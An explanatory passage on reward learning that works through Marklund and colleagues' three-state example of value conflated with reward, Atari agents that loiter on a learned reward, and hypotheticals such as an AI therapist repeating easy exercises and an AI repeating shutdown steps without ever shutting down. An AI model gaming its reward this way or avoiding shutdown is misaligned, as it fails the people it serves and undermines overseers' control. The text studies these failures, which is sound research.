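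Turner's argument is a reason to avoid designs that search for errors in the critic, but an agent can still act on an error that its usual reasoning leads it to. For example, if an agent's value function rates counterfeit money as highly as real money, the agent may print counterfeits without trying to fool its critic.

Whether the argument applies to Byrnes's agent depends on the planner. If the planner generates many different plans and takes the one with the highest predicted value, it will tend to select plans whose value is overestimated. If the agent's current values also influence which plans it considers, the agent is closer to Turner's alternative. Such an agent need not try to raise its own predictions by tampering with its value function, because it judges the results of tampering by its current values. For example, an agent that values clean rooms would have no reason to prefer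 a future in which it had changed its values and the rooms stayed dirty.

DDPG also doesn't necessarily produce an agent that seeks high evaluations, although it trains the actor to increase the critic's output. The trained actor runs without the critic, so it could seek high evaluations only if its own network had learned to represent and pursue them.

### When estimates of value become part of the reward

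The arguments so far concern critics that fail to match the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines the reverse confusion, in which people's estimates of later reward become part of the reward itself. Suppose an assistant learns what Alice likes by watching her choices, and she chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. If the assistant assumes she wants vegetables for their own sake, it will cook them more often instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

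The main example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and can either stay there or continue to the terminal state, where the reward is a large number M. From there it returns to the common state. The agent's goal is to maximize its average reward per step.

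With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

The instrumental state is still valuable to an agent that will move on. Being there instead of in the common state saves an average of 15 steps, worth 15 × 1.12, or about 16.8. Relative to the common state, the terminal state has a value of about 18.9.

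Suppose the designers train the agent on a mixture of the true reward and these values. Marklund and colleagues call the share of value in the mixture the degree of conflation. The table shows each policy's average mixed reward and the true reward from choosing the policy with the higher average.

| Share of value in the mixture | Mixed reward per step, always moving on | Mixed reward per step, staying in the instrumental state | True reward per step of the better policy |
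|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.12 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 15% | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

Once value makes up more than about 12.6% of the mixture, the best policy for the mixed reward is to stay in the instrumental state forever. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a share of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

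The instrumental state is valuable only because it leads to the terminal state. When value becomes part of the reward, the agent collects some of that value at every step without ever moving on. Potential-based shaping avoids this. With γ = 1, an agent that stays where it is gets no bonus, so its reward in the instrumental state remains −1.

A better critic would not solve this problem. A critic trained on the mixed reward in the 15% row could correctly predict that staying earns 1.66 per step and moving on earns 1.26. The agent would do badly because its reward was wrong, even if the critic made no errors.

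Marklund and colleagues show how this mixture can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. The usual method is to show people two short sequences of states and assume that they prefer the one with more total reward. But people also consider where each sequence ends. If two one-step sequences start in the same state, the reward there cancels out of the comparison, and people choose according to the values of the states that follow. The program attributes the preference to the rewards of those states. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, as in the last row of the table. Longer sequences give a mixture of reward and value.

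Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there indefinitely because the learned reward gave it credit for being there. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues think this agent may also have received credit for nearly catching the suspect, which is a different mistake.

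Under this argument, the problem is likely where states with high reward are hard to revisit and valuable states with low reward are easy to revisit. One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist an urge for a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the therapist may keep repeating the first exercise, because a patient who recovers leaves and provides no more reward.

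In another case, people want an AI to shut itself down. If it gets a reward for each step toward shutting down, it may repeat those steps instead of shutting down. Researchers more often worry that an agent will avoid shutdown because staying on helps it achieve some other goal. Here, staying on lets it keep collecting a reward that was meant to make it shut down.

These cases are illustrations, and the proof about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards probably won't be exact mixtures of reward and value, although they expect people's estimates of future reward to strongly influence these learned rewards.

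A possible remedy is to interpret people's choices as information about advantages. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who note that using the exact advantages of the best policy as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In the three-state example, the reward would then be about −2.1 per step for staying in the instrumental state and 0 for moving on. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several tasks when trained on a learned reward that only approximated the advantages.
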